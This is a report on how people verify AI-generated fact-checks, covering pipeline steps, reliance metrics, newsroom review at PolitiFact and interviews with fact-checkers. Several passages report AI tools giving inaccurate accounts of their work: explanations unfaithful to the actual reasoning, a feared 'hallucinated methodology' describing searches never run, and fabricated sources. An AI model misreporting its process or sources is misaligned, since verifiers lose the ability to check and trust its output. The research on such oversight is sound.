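# What human verifiers need to see to catch errors in AI fact-checking

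## How an AI fact-check is made and reviewed

Automated fact-checking uses software to find evidence on a factual claim, judge from that evidence whether the claim is true, and report the result. Professional fact-checkers cannot keep pace with the volume of material online, so developers have turned to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers and describes the tools as support for human decisions, with a person making the final judgment. That person, the verifier, reads the AI's fact-check and accepts, rejects or corrects it.

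Verifiers work under quite different conditions. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes running an AI agent overnight on 82 photos collected from the social network X and reviewing the results the next morning. In X's Community Notes programme, users attach corrections to posts, and AI systems now write many of these notes. Eight AI bots write half of all notes, according to a headline in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that a note appears only after enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate.

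### From a claim to a verdict

Researchers count and name the steps differently, but most systems split a text into claims, search for evidence, select passages, compare them with the claim, issue a verdict and write an explanation. For example, a system might check a poster about wind power that has circulated online since 2015 under the name of the Canadian author Thomas Homer-Dixon. Its main claim is that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without ever producing the energy that went into building it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used this claim in an experiment in which 208 people reviewed AI fact-checks.

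An AI fact-check starts by splitting the text, because a text often makes several claims at once. The poster gives the weight of steel, coal and iron ore behind a two-megawatt windmill, makes the claim about energy, and, by carrying Homer-Dixon's name, implies that he wrote it. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) sets out a procedure in which an LLM breaks a complex claim into sub-claims and then looks for evidence on them. The system must then combine the results. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a claim as supported if and only if every one of its sub-claims is supported. Under that rule, the poster could give the right weight of steel and still fail because another sub-claim is unsupported. If the model leaves out a sub-claim when it splits the text, that sub-claim is never checked.

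Next the system searches for evidence and selects passages. Warren and colleagues took their claims and evidence from a dataset called DRUID, which *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built DRUID from claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, they took the fact-checker's summary and added the top 20 results from Google and the top 20 from Bing. They split the web pages into paragraphs, used a model to rank them by relevance to the claim, and kept the highest-ranked ones, for a maximum of five pieces of evidence per claim. Human annotators then judged what each piece showed. Half of the automatically retrieved passages did not clearly support or refute the claim or had too little information to settle it, which suggests that an AI fact-checker often has to work with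 inconclusive evidence.

For the windmill claim, the AI received two short documents:

- Evidence 1 comes from an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Putterman (2019), in *No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy*. The excerpt reports that the poster leaves out part of the original text, and that a windmill on a good site could pay back its energy in three years or less.
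- Evidence 2 is one sentence from Science Feedback's *Meme image falsely claims wind turbines produce less energy*, a page on which scientists review the claim. The sentence calls the claim inaccurate, because analyses of the energy used in production do not show that it exceeds the turbine's lifetime output.

Both documents are fact-checks, so the AI was reading other people's verdicts rather than primary sources such as a study of turbines or the book the poster's text came from. For this reason, Hagström and colleagues treat fact-checking pages as a likely source of "leaked" information, which a system checking a brand-new claim would not have. The sentence selected from the Science Feedback page also omits a useful figure. Scientists quoted on the full page say the average wind farm studied produces about 20 times the energy used to make it.

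Some newer systems have no fixed search procedure. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) works in up to eight rounds and chooses among four tools: a web search, two searches of scholarly papers, and a program for running code. It then returns a verdict, a confidence score, its reasoning and, optionally, references to sources. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a single compact model to decide how to reword its queries, which sources to inspect and when to stop. Because the search differs from claim to claim, a verifier cannot tell from the system's general design what the AI looked at for a particular claim. The verifier needs an evidence trail that records what the AI searched for, found and selected, and which passage supports which statement.

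The model then compares the claim with the selected passages and gives a verdict, usually "true", "false" or "not enough evidence". Warren and colleagues gave the windmill claim and its two documents to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. It returned "False" with a certainty of 31%, computed from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers.

In the last step, the AI writes an explanation to justify the verdict. Sometimes this explanation cannot be an account of how the AI reached the verdict, though a reader may take it for one. In 2026, CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for fact-checking researchers, added writing a complete fact-checking article to its pipeline. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) receives the professional fact-checker's verdict at the start and writes an article to support it. That is a sensible way to draft an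 article, but the text cannot show how anyone reached the verdict. A verifier cannot tell from fluent prose alone whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led the AI to its answer.

### What the verifier decides

Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw the claim, the verdict, the certainty score and an explanation, and could click on two boxes to read the evidence. They had five minutes per claim to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Those who chose "Do more research" then indicated whether they thought the AI was incorrect, needed more information, or had some other reason.

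The researchers had first planned to ask simply whether the claim was true or false. In trial sessions, where testers spoke their thoughts aloud, people often read the evidence, formed their own view and paid little attention to the AI. Changing the question, and adding the time limit, moved their attention to the AI's work. It is easy to run the two tasks together, and there is a further question about the AI's reasons. A verifier may have to ask:

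1. Is the claim true?
2. Is the AI's verdict right?
3. Is the AI's reasoning sound?

The windmill claim shows how much the answers can differ. The sentence on the poster is from a chapter by the earth scientist David Hughes in *Carbon Shift*, a 2009 book that Homer-Dixon co-edited. Hughes writes that a windmill could repay the energy spent on it in three years or less at a good site, but that in a poor location "energy payback may be never". The poster omits the good site. Because the sentence includes the word "could", it is literally true of a turbine in a place with hardly any wind. Homer-Dixon, in *No . . . I did not say wind energy is ‘Idiot Power’*, calls that point trivial, since nobody has a reason to put a turbine there. The claim is false as a statement about wind power in general, which is how it reads on the poster. One of the scientists on the Science Feedback page puts the payback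 time at three to six months and the expected lifetime of a turbine at about 25 years.

Whether "False" is the right verdict depends on how the verifier reads the claim. Full Fact's *Overblown* (2019) rates the claim incorrect while allowing that it could in theory be true of badly placed turbines, and Warren and colleagues also scored the AI's verdict as correct. "Misleading" would arguably fit better, but the AI did not have that label. A careful participant who thought of the windless hilltop and asked for more research would have had a valid point about the claim, but Warren and colleagues would still have counted that response as declining a correct verdict.

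The AI's reasoning also contains two mistakes, though neither overturns the verdict. Warren and colleagues had the same model generate two kinds of explanation, made minor edits to them, and showed each kind to a different group of participants. The one meant to explain the AI's certainty treats the PolitiFact headline as a direct contradiction of the claim. According to the headline, a professor did not say the sentence, but who wrote it has no bearing on how much energy a turbine produces. The other explanation argues for the verdict using the better passage, on payback at good sites, but presents PolitiFact's paraphrase as the "original quote".

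The experiment also includes the opposite case, in which the AI had good evidence but gave the wrong verdict. The claim was that Lagan Valley is among the least wooded parts of Northern Ireland. The AI judged it false with 78% certainty, although one of its two documents concluded that the evidence supported the claim.

For this reason, some researchers now measure whether the AI's advice is correct separately from whether its explanation is correct, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). A flaw in the explanation is a reason to check the fact-check more closely, but verifiers who reject every fact-check with such a flaw will discard many correct verdicts. They will also pass some wrong verdicts if they accept every tidy explanation.

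### Measuring whether verifiers catch errors

Researchers describe two ways a verifier can fail: overreliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring the answer when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. A verifier can distrust a system and still approve its output, for instance because the queue is long.

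*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of cases the AI got wrong in which the person's decision matched the AI's, and underreliance as the share of cases the AI got right in which the person's decision differed. The error detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the verifier does not accept, or 100% minus overreliance. If an AI makes ten errors and the verifier approves four of them, overreliance is 40% and the error detection rate is 60%.

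The error detection rate should be reported with underreliance, because a verifier who rejects everything detects every error. The rate also doesn't show why verifiers miss errors. Someone who approves a false verdict may have been swayed by the AI, or may have already believed the same falsehood. To distinguish these cases, experimenters have to record each person's opinion before showing them the AI's answer. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of stepwise procedure.

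Accuracy is the more familiar measure, and 16 of those 22 studies reported it, against 13 for overreliance and 8 for underreliance. For the question of who catches errors it can mislead badly. Let p be the AI's own accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Then:

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

If verdicts can only be true or false, rejecting a wrong verdict yields the right one. Accuracy when the AI is wrong is then the error detection rate, and accuracy when the AI is right is 100% minus underreliance. Suppose a verifier approves everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, which looks good even though they catch no errors.

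A second hypothetical verifier reads the evidence, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct verdicts. The table compares these two verifiers with a third who rejects every verdict, first with the 90% accurate AI and then with one that is 50% accurate.

| Verifier | Correct verdicts approved | Error detection rate | Overall accuracy, AI 90% accurate | Overall accuracy, AI 50% accurate |
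|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Reads the evidence | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |

With the better AI, the verifier who reads the evidence scores lower than the one who approves everything because of the weight p. When the AI is right nine times in ten, wrongly rejecting one more percentage point of its correct verdicts cancels the gain from catching nine more percentage points of its errors. An organisation that judged verifiers by accuracy alone would therefore reward them for approving verdicts without checking the evidence.

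How often a verifier agrees with the AI is also a poor guide to how well they catch its errors. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) describe an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. At that same rate of agreement, the person's accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they override only correct ones. This range narrows as the person follows the AI more often, and a person who always follows it is exactly as accurate as the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish its right advice from its wrong advice.

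How often the AI is wrong also affects whether experimental results apply to real work. Researchers include many wrong answers so that they can study how people respond to them. Four of the eight verdicts in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were wrong, as were four of the twelve loan recommendations that Jakubik and colleagues tested. A display that raises accuracy in such a study by making people more suspicious could lower it in a newsroom whose AI is wrong one time in twenty.

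## How newsrooms check a fact-check before publishing it

Professional fact-checking organisations reviewed their own fact-checks long before AI systems began writing them. One person researches a claim and drafts an article, and at least one colleague examines the draft before publication. That colleague does much the same job as someone verifying an AI fact-check, so the newsroom procedure is a natural standard for AI review.

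The most detailed account of how newsrooms check a fact-check before publishing it is an ethnography of three US organisations: PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column. In *Deciding What's True*, Graves (2016) follows their journalists through their daily routine. Graves (2013), in a dissertation of the same title, describes the fieldwork. He conducted more than 30 interviews, observed for about 160 hours, and sat in on eight days of training. He also spent two weeks as an unpaid member of PolitiFact's staff, writing fact-checks under his own name.

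Later researchers covered more countries but relied mainly on interviews:

- Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022), in *True or False*, interviewed 21 fact-checkers in 19 countries, most of them at independent organisations.
- Juneja and Mitra (2022), in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, interviewed 26 people from 16 teams or organisations. They included editors, and in-house checkers who verify a publication's own stories before they appear.
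- Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, interviewed nine fact-checkers at five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations, then surveyed 24 people in 20 European countries about the problems they face.

Interviews record how people describe their work, which may differ from what they do. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) was meant to be based on watching fact-checkers at Full Fact and a UK news organisation, but the pandemic prevented that, so it relies on eight interviews instead. Evidence about review outside the United States therefore rests largely on self-report. *Show Me the Work* (2025) also relies on self-report, from ten interviews about what professionals want from AI tools.

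### One claim, from broadcast to verdict

On 4 February 2011, during the uprising in Egypt, the Fox News host Glenn Beck told viewers that members of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamic political organisation, had "openly stated they want to declare war on Israel". Graves checked this claim for PolitiFact, and his account describes both the research and the review.

Graves found the claim by reading transcripts of political talk shows. PolitiFact's staff and interns kept a spreadsheet of such statements, and editors marked the promising ones. An editor approved this one. PolitiFact rates one statement at a time, usually a verbatim quotation, so everyone who later handles the article knows which words they are judging. In the same passage, Beck had also predicted that the Brotherhood would seize power and end the peace treaty with Israel. Graves left those claims out with an editor's agreement,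 whereas an AI system can drop a sub-claim when it splits a text without anyone agreeing to the choice.

PolitiFact requires its reporters to contact the person who made the claim, and encourages them to do so first. Colleagues warned Graves that Beck's staff never replied to fact-checkers, so he went on to look for the claim's origin. Three days before the broadcast, Beck had quoted a "top official" of the Brotherhood as saying that Egyptians should be prepared for war with Israel. The earliest English version Graves could find was in the *Jerusalem Post*, which credited *Calcalist*, a Hebrew-language business paper. *Calcalist* had taken the remark from Al-Alam, an Iranian news network that broadcasts in Arabic.

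Graves searched Al-Alam's website for an hour or more without finding the original. He then translated the speaker's name, Muhammad Ghannem, into Arabic and pasted it into the site's search box, which brought up an article that he read with Google Translate. The article was about US support for the Egyptian military, and the remark appeared halfway down, paraphrased by the reporter. The *Jerusalem Post*'s headline later attributed the remark to the Muslim Brotherhood itself.

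The verdict now depended on whether Ghannem spoke for the organisation. Graves knew little about the Brotherhood, so he emailed experts at three think tanks. One replied with the names of four academics. All four told him that Ghannem did not sit on the Brotherhood's governing council and that Beck had grossly misrepresented its aims. Graves drafted the article and gave the claim a provisional rating of "False".

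After a first round of edits, three PolitiFact editors met to decide the rating. The staff jokingly call this panel the "star chamber". The writer does not have a vote. The editors compare the provisional rating with PolitiFact's written definitions, its guiding principles and its earlier rulings. Two of these principles are that a claim's exact wording matters and that its context matters. All three editors agreed on "False", and PolitiFact published the article on 15 February with a list of 18 sources.

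Other organisations divide the work differently. The table combines the handovers that Graves observed at PolitiFact with those that Juneja and Mitra heard about elsewhere. Few organisations are likely to have all of them.

| Who takes over | What they receive | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| News desk editor | A pitch, with a plan for testing the claim | Whether the claim is important, widespread or harmful, and whether records can settle it |
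| First copy editor | The draft in a shared document, with its verdict and linked sources | Whether the writer has understood the claim, used several primary sources and reached a conclusion that follows from them; whether the links work |
| Rating panel (PolitiFact) | The edited draft and a provisional rating | Whether the rating fits the definitions, the principles and past rulings |
| Later copy editors | The revised draft | Language, flow and interest to readers |
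| Readers | The article and its sources | Anything they care to repeat |

The first copy editor has the most power to stop a bad fact-check. One editor told Juneja and Mitra that they read each draft three times before changing anything, to see whether the refutation holds. If it doesn't, the draft goes back to the news desk and the fact-checker has to resolve the queries. Reviewers in Micallef and colleagues' study also check whether the writer followed the right procedure and considered all sides, and whether the conclusion matches the body of the report. At larger organisations the editors usually set the rating after this review, while small teams decide it together. A Nigerian interviewee said that at least three colleagues check each report. Hrckova and colleagues heard that fact-checkers in Central Europe always consult at least one editor before publishing.

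### Why a second person can find a mistake

The draft gives the source of each statement, so an editor can open the source and catch an error without redoing the whole investigation. This works better the closer the source is to the original record. FactCheck.org teaches its interns to listen to a recording where one exists, because transcripts can be wrong. One intern found a transcript in which the politician Sarah Palin referred to $46 billion, when she had said four to six billion. An editor who checked the draft only against that transcript would have missed the error.

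The editor also needs to see what surrounds the quoted passage. While seeking the 2008 Republican nomination, Mitt Romney blamed President Bill Clinton for weakening the US military. As evidence, a member of Romney's staff sent PolitiFact a page of the federal budget that showed defence spending falling under Clinton. Graves reports that the same page showed the decline beginning under Clinton's Republican predecessor, George H. W. Bush. An editor who saw only the figures for the Clinton years would have had no reason to object.

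People can find some errors only by repeating the work. In 2011 Representative Michele Bachmann said that a family barbecue cost 29% more than the year before because of President Obama's policies. A PolitiFact reporter traced the number to the *New York Post*, which had calculated it from food prices in New York City. The reporter recalculated the cost of each ingredient with national price data and found an increase of 10%. A working link to the *Post* article would not have exposed the problem, because the article did contain the 29% figure.

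In-house checkers get more material than most editors. According to Juneja and Mitra, they receive the reporter's story and all the source material behind it, and go through it line by line. Where a source is missing, they look for a primary document such as a death certificate or a house deed. Having all the material also lets them notice evidence the reporter collected but left out, which they couldn't find from a list of cited sources.

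It is much less clear how many mistakes these reviews catch. PolitiFact staff told Graves that the panel keeps the writer's original rating in roughly 90% of cases. That could mean the drafts are good or the panel is lenient. To find out which, someone would have to know which drafts were wrong. The newsroom procedure is still a sensible model, but these studies give no error detection rate to use as a target for AI review.

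### What the profession's code requires

The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles requires certified signatories to identify their sources in enough detail for readers to replicate the work. Signatories must also be open about their methods and have an open policy on corrections. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) examine the code in *SoK* as part of a review of formal methods, which are techniques for producing machine-checkable evidence about what a system does.

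Kekatos and colleagues point out that four of the code's five commitments, those on fairness, sources, methodology and corrections, constrain the process rather than the output. The fifth covers disclosure of who funds and runs the organisation, which doesn't determine the verdict either. An organisation could follow the whole code and still publish a wrong verdict, but it would have given readers the means to find the mistake.

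Two days after PolitiFact published its Beck article, a writer on Beck's website went through it point by point. He noted that PolitiFact accepted that Beck had quoted the *Jerusalem Post* accurately, and cited violent statements about Israel by a popular cleric whom a German magazine had called an intellectual leader of the Brotherhood. Because the article gave its sources and reasoning, the critic could identify the exact step he rejected: the decision about who speaks for the Brotherhood. The sources could not settle that question for him. Graves records no change to the rating.

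Kekatos and colleagues distinguish the code's requirement that others can audit the work from a stricter one they propose, that the evidence must entail the justification. They also say that an automated fact-check, even one with evidence and an explanation, usually doesn't record which document settled the question or what would have had to be different for the verdict to change. An AI fact-check can therefore have the verdict, prose and links of a newsroom's published article but lack much of what the code is meant to protect.

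Editors also need a record when they correct a fact-check, because they have to know what the original verdict rested on. In his 2012 State of the Union address, President Obama said that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months. PolitiFact found the figure accurate but rated the statement "Half True" because it judged that Obama was implicitly taking credit for the jobs. Readers objected, and some editors thought the rating too harsh. The next morning PolitiFact changed it to "Mostly True", published an explanation and kept the original version online. The editors still accepted the job figures but had reconsidered how strongly Obama was claiming credit. They could revise that one judgement because the first article had stated it.

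Such changes of rating were extremely rare at PolitiFact, according to Graves. He also describes how, in 2011, PolitiFact renamed its "Barely True" rating "Mostly False" and applied the new name to every old article that had received it, without rechecking the claims. Graves thought some of those claims would probably have received a milder rating under the new wording. Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specifies how a fact-checker should revise a published verdict when new evidence appears. Organisations revise verdicts by hand, under their own published policies.

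### How far practice matches the procedure

Published fact-checks leave out parts of the research behind them. PolitiFact gives new writers a paragraph-by-paragraph template for recounting which claim they chose, whom they called, what documents they found and what they concluded. The article on Beck listed four interviews with scholars, which a reader could easily take for four separate choices, but one person had suggested all four names. Source lists also have no place for an influence that Graves admits: the way the quotation had spread began to affect his judgement, because he wondered why leading US news outlets had not covered it if it was so important.

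PolitiFact considered publishing its research and interview notes with each article, but reporters objected that their sources would stop taking their calls. The lack of published notes matters less inside the newsroom, where an editor can ask the writer how they found the experts. A verifier who asks an AI system the same question cannot count on a faithful answer, and needs a record of how the system found its evidence.

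Disagreement among reviewers also tends to disappear from the published rating. In February 2011 Romney said that more people were out of work in America than were working in Canada. Official unemployment figures did not support this, and Romney's staff relied on a broader measure that included people who had settled for part-time work. One PolitiFact editor believed that the official figures understate unemployment and argued for a milder rating than "False". The panel reconvened twice and replaced an undecided member before it agreed. It kept "False", and the writer added several sentences to show more empathy for the unemployed. The one-word rating looks as certain as the unanimous one for Beck.

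Time limits what a reviewer can do. Most of the panel sessions that Graves watched took 10 or 15 minutes, while his notes on the Beck claim cover four days. In 15 minutes, a panel can test whether the rating follows from the draft, but it has to trust that the writer searched well. A fact-checker in Kazakhstan told Micallef and colleagues that he needs about half an hour to write an article after finishing the research, and another half hour to edit and publish it. When another organisation has already checked a claim, some of their interviewees save time by consulting one expert and linking to the earlier fact-check.

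It is harder to say how often a deadline cuts the review itself short. Interviewees call review slow, and *Inside fact-checking* (Holan, 2016), a conversation between a PolitiFact editor and Graves, mentions competitive pressure to publish. But people describing their routine to a researcher may leave out the days they skipped part of it. In-house checkers with fixed publication dates told Juneja and Mitra that they plan around deadlines by starting with the claims that will take longest, and one sends queries to the writer in daily batches so that they do not pile up at the end.

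Some of the judgements in a fact-check are also hard to write down. The fact-checkers interviewed by Hrckova and colleagues called verification an "intuitive process" that comes from long practice, and most said they notice a questionable source "at first sight". Only one listed warning signs, including a missing author, past problems with the source, and quotations out of context. Trainees at PolitiFact and FactCheck.org heard that certain think tanks and experts are "academically solid" despite their political leanings. Graves regards this as tacit knowledge, which journalists pick up from one another and from experience. An editor with this knowledge may see at once that a writer has chosen a weak expert, but colleagues with the same training may share blind spots.

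Graves was new to the job and did not know which Middle East experts to consult, so he started with three well-known think tanks, though he was aware that critics fault journalists for relying on that circle. His editors could see whom he had interviewed, but they would have needed to know something about the field, or talk to him, to judge whether those were the right people.

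## What professional fact-checkers ask AI tools to show

An editor who doubts a step in a draft can ask the writer about it. In June and July 2024, Greta Warren, Irina Shklovski and Isabelle Augenstein asked ten professional fact-checkers what an AI tool would have to show them in place of a writer's answers. Their study, *Show Me the Work*, covers each stage of a fact-check. Warren and Shklovski later worked on the windmill experiment.

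The ten participants came from five continents. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations in Argentina, India, Ireland, the US, Nigeria, Poland and Zimbabwe, and two were freelance investigative journalists in Ukraine and the US. The researchers struggled to find even ten, possibly because several large elections were under way, and they discarded more than 200 bogus replies to their advertisement.

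Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants described how they had checked a recent claim, then imagined an AI assistant for each step and said what would help them make sure it was working correctly. New themes stopped appearing after eight interviews, so the list of needs is probably fairly complete for people like these, but ten people are too few to show how common each need is. Many of the answers concern tools the participants had never used. Most of their existing tools did one job, such as spotting automated accounts or manipulated video.

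### What they want to see at each stage

Participants asked for the least information when software only suggested claims to check. They found such tools useful for monitoring social media and live debates, and a poor suggestion did little harm because they used several tools and chose the claims themselves. A Nigerian journalist had guessed that Full Fact's debate tool tended to pick out figures and words such as "highest" and "lowest", and that was enough to help him decide how to use it. But the researchers see a risk of bias, since a tool may favour some kinds of claim over others. A fact-checker could easily miss this because the tool doesn't list the claims it passed over.

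Participants consider the search for evidence the core of their job, and they asked for more detail about it. They wanted to know which terms the AI had searched for, which sources it had checked, why it treated a document as relevant and how credible the source was. A US journalist said she would open every source to see whether it supported what the AI had written. There is good reason to ask about relevance. *Show Me the Work* cites a 2019 newsroom trial in which journalists judged that only 58% of the evidence sentences retrieved by an automated tool were relevant to the claim.

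Credibility takes more work to assess. The director of a Polish organisation said he checks whether a dataset covers the right period, whether anyone has criticised its method, and whether anyone has modified the data. A "reliable" label alone would provide none of this information.

Sometimes no document can confirm or refute a claim. The Ukrainian journalist once had a figure that she could not verify herself, so she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. An AI system that only searches the web cannot consult experts, but it could report which piece of information it failed to find, so the verifier would know what to ask one.

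For the verdict, participants wanted to see the evidence the AI had relied on, the steps from that evidence to its conclusion, and the reasons for any doubt. How much detail to show depends on the verdict. Participants found half-true claims harder to explain than false ones because readers need more context. The Polish director would rather readers remembered a sentence than the word "false", for example a sentence saying that a claim goes against the most recent reports, though he admitted that the choice of verbs can also sway people. For the windmill claim, a sentence could have distinguished the windless hilltop from wind power in general.

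The table lists what participants asked for, with the use a verifier could make of each item.

| Stage | What fact-checkers ask the tool to show | What a verifier could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Search keywords; the features that made the tool pick a claim | Notice which kinds of claim it may overlook |
| Finding evidence | Search terms; sources checked; why each is relevant; how credible each is | Repeat the search, look for gaps and discard weak sources |
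| Deciding the verdict | Evidence used, down to the passage or moment; steps from evidence to verdict; reasons for doubt; missing information | Open the passage, test each step and see what still needs research |
| Publishing | Search terms and steps that readers can repeat; extra detail for mixed verdicts and complex claims | Let outsiders find a mistake |
| The tool in general | Who built and funded it; its training data, including the languages | Judge where it is likely to fail |

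The display in the windmill experiment showed only some of the items on this list. It left out the search terms and the pages that the search had found and rejected, so participants could not tell from the display whether better evidence was available.

### Primary sources and repeatable steps

Participants strongly preferred primary sources such as court documents, official statements, raw data and recordings. To check a claim about migration, one Polish fact-checker looks for the authorities' own figures or asks them for a statement. The Ukrainian journalist avoids citing news reports because they add the reporter's interpretation. News reports can also repeat mistakes, as the *New York Post* article behind the 29% barbecue claim did.

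Automated systems, by contrast, tend to rely on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks, partly because primary sources are messier and come in more formats. According to *Show Me the Work*, they also usually assess each document separately, whereas fact-checkers compare sources as they go. In the windmill case, a verifier who wanted the primary source would have had to find Hughes's chapter in *Carbon Shift* without the AI's help.

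Nine of the ten participants talked about making a fact-check replicable. One described guiding readers through each step: open this website, choose this database, go to page 43. Another uses only free tools for detecting AI-generated media, because readers could not repeat a check that required a paid subscription. To meet this standard, an AI tool would have to record where it looked, what it typed and why it chose one source over another. Research on explaining automated fact-checks had concentrated on the narrower task of showing how the evidence supports the verdict.

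The difference matters because a well-reasoned argument for a verdict can still rest on a careless search. If the record shows that the AI searched only for the exact wording of a claim, a verifier can try other words. Replication here means that a person can follow the recorded steps. Running the same AI again is a weaker check, since it may search differently or repeat its mistake.

### Why, how and who

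The researchers sort the questions that participants would ask about an AI verdict into three groups: why the tool gave that verdict, how it got there, and who built and trained it.

Eight participants answered the "why" question by asking for sources. They wanted an explanation to show them where to check. Another participant, a Polish fact-checker who examines suspected deepfakes, asked for timestamps and screenshots so she could examine the second when a speaker's lips move wrongly and show readers the same clip.

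A certainty score alone did not serve this purpose. The Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" The Polish fact-checker who seeks out official figures said that a score of 70% would make him more sceptical unless the tool also gave a reason, such as that the scientist behind a key report had often had papers retracted. He could check that reason and use it to identify which source to replace.

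Not everyone disliked scores. An Indian fact-checker recalled being about 50% sure that a piece of media was AI-generated and becoming more confident when a detection tool also flagged it. That added confidence helps when the tool is right, but it leads the fact-checker to drop a useful doubt and make an error when the tool is wrong but reports high confidence.

Participants wanted AI tools to explain their methods in terms of fact-checkers' own work. The US journalist had once followed a tool's link to an explanation of its method and found a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She appreciated the openness but could not understand the paper, and doubted that other journalists would. She would rather read that the tool had searched a person's posts from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords. Three other participants worried that a full account of the process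 would be too technical or take too long to read.

Seven participants asked about the "who", mainly to learn what data a tool's developers had trained it on. This was a practical concern for people working outside the US and Western Europe. The Nigerian journalist found that most tools could not understand his accent, and others had poor results in languages other than English. The Ukrainian journalist also wanted to know about a tool's founders, finances and testing. Such facts help a verifier decide when to be careful, for instance with a transcript of Nigerian speech, but they cannot show which transcript is wrong because they apply equally to every output.

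### Whether the explanation must match what the AI did

Participants disagreed about whether an explanation had to be faithful to how the tool works. Three, from Poland, Zimbabwe and an organisation working in Ireland and the US, wanted an explanation they could understand and pass on to readers, even if the tool did not work that way. The Polish fact-checker who asked for timestamps accepted that "maybe it's not working like that, inside this black box", but a list of clues that a video was fake would still be useful to her.

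The US journalist feared that the AI might be "hallucinating the methodology", describing a procedure it had never carried out. She would need a lot of confidence in a tool before using its account of its own procedure.

The researchers conclude that explanations have to be both faithful and understandable, and that the balance depends on the audience and the situation. But the two women were also thinking of different kinds of statement. If a tool points to a moment when the lips and the sound do not match, anyone can watch the clip and check. The mismatch is evidence whether or not it led the model to its verdict. A verifier cannot check a statement that the AI searched 12 months of posts in the same way, because the results do not show whether the search took place. If it did not, the verifier may still conclude that there was nothing to find.

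For this reason, the record of searches and sources has to be accurate even if the rest of the explanation is simplified. Software can log each query as it runs, so the model does not have to describe its searches afterwards. Getting an accurate account of the model's reasoning is harder, and logging does not solve that problem, because the model may list five documents correctly and still misstate which one settled the verdict.

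Professional fact-checkers simplify the accounts of their own research too. The Polish director called research "chaotic" and said he takes care to present the story step by step. But he was leaving out dead ends, whereas the US journalist worried about an account that adds steps nobody took.

### What other interviews add

In an earlier and wider study, *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations in 19 countries between October 2023 and January 2024. Every participant insisted that a person must review AI-generated content before publication. One had found ChatGPT largely unusable because it made up sources. Another wondered how an AI would choose experts, and whether it would notice that one of them had been disgraced. That adds another request, for the AI to show why it picked an expert, because a link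 to the expert's statement does not show this.

A participant who develops AI for fact-checking pointed out that academic tests use old claims, for which a search engine finds plenty of relevant material. When a claim first appears, that material may not exist yet. A tool that displays plenty of evidence in a test could therefore display almost none in use, which makes it more important for the tool to show what it has not found.

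Newer AI systems search the web and link to what they find, but fact-checkers still complain about sources. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Some only used chatbots, while others worked at organisations that had built their own systems or offered a fact-checking chatbot to the public. Interviewees reported hallucinations, difficulty tracing sources, and trouble dealing with the uncertainty that comes from a model's probabilistic output.

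The same interviews, held between May and September 2025, covered AI-written Community Notes. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), participants described fabricated citations and fluent but misleading text, and one warned that AI can sound "persuasive and confident even when inaccurate". They wanted people to supervise any AI that writes notes. Many also proposed dividing the work by risk, with community contributors handling simple cases, such as an old photo presented as new, and professionals investigating contested or potentially harmful claims. The full list of requested items would then matter most for the difficult claims.

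All this checking takes time, and for some fact-checkers it cancels the benefit of using AI. One person Wolfe and Mitra interviewed said finding the information directly was just as quick, because the staff would double-check the AI's answer anyway. Participants had mixed views on having AI produce content for a person to verify, but several were interested in having AI check what people write. One had used ChatGPT to build a small app that looks for misspellings and geographical errors in drafts. Another described a Sudanese newsroom that was developing a way for a model to look for inaccurate assumptions in finished articles.

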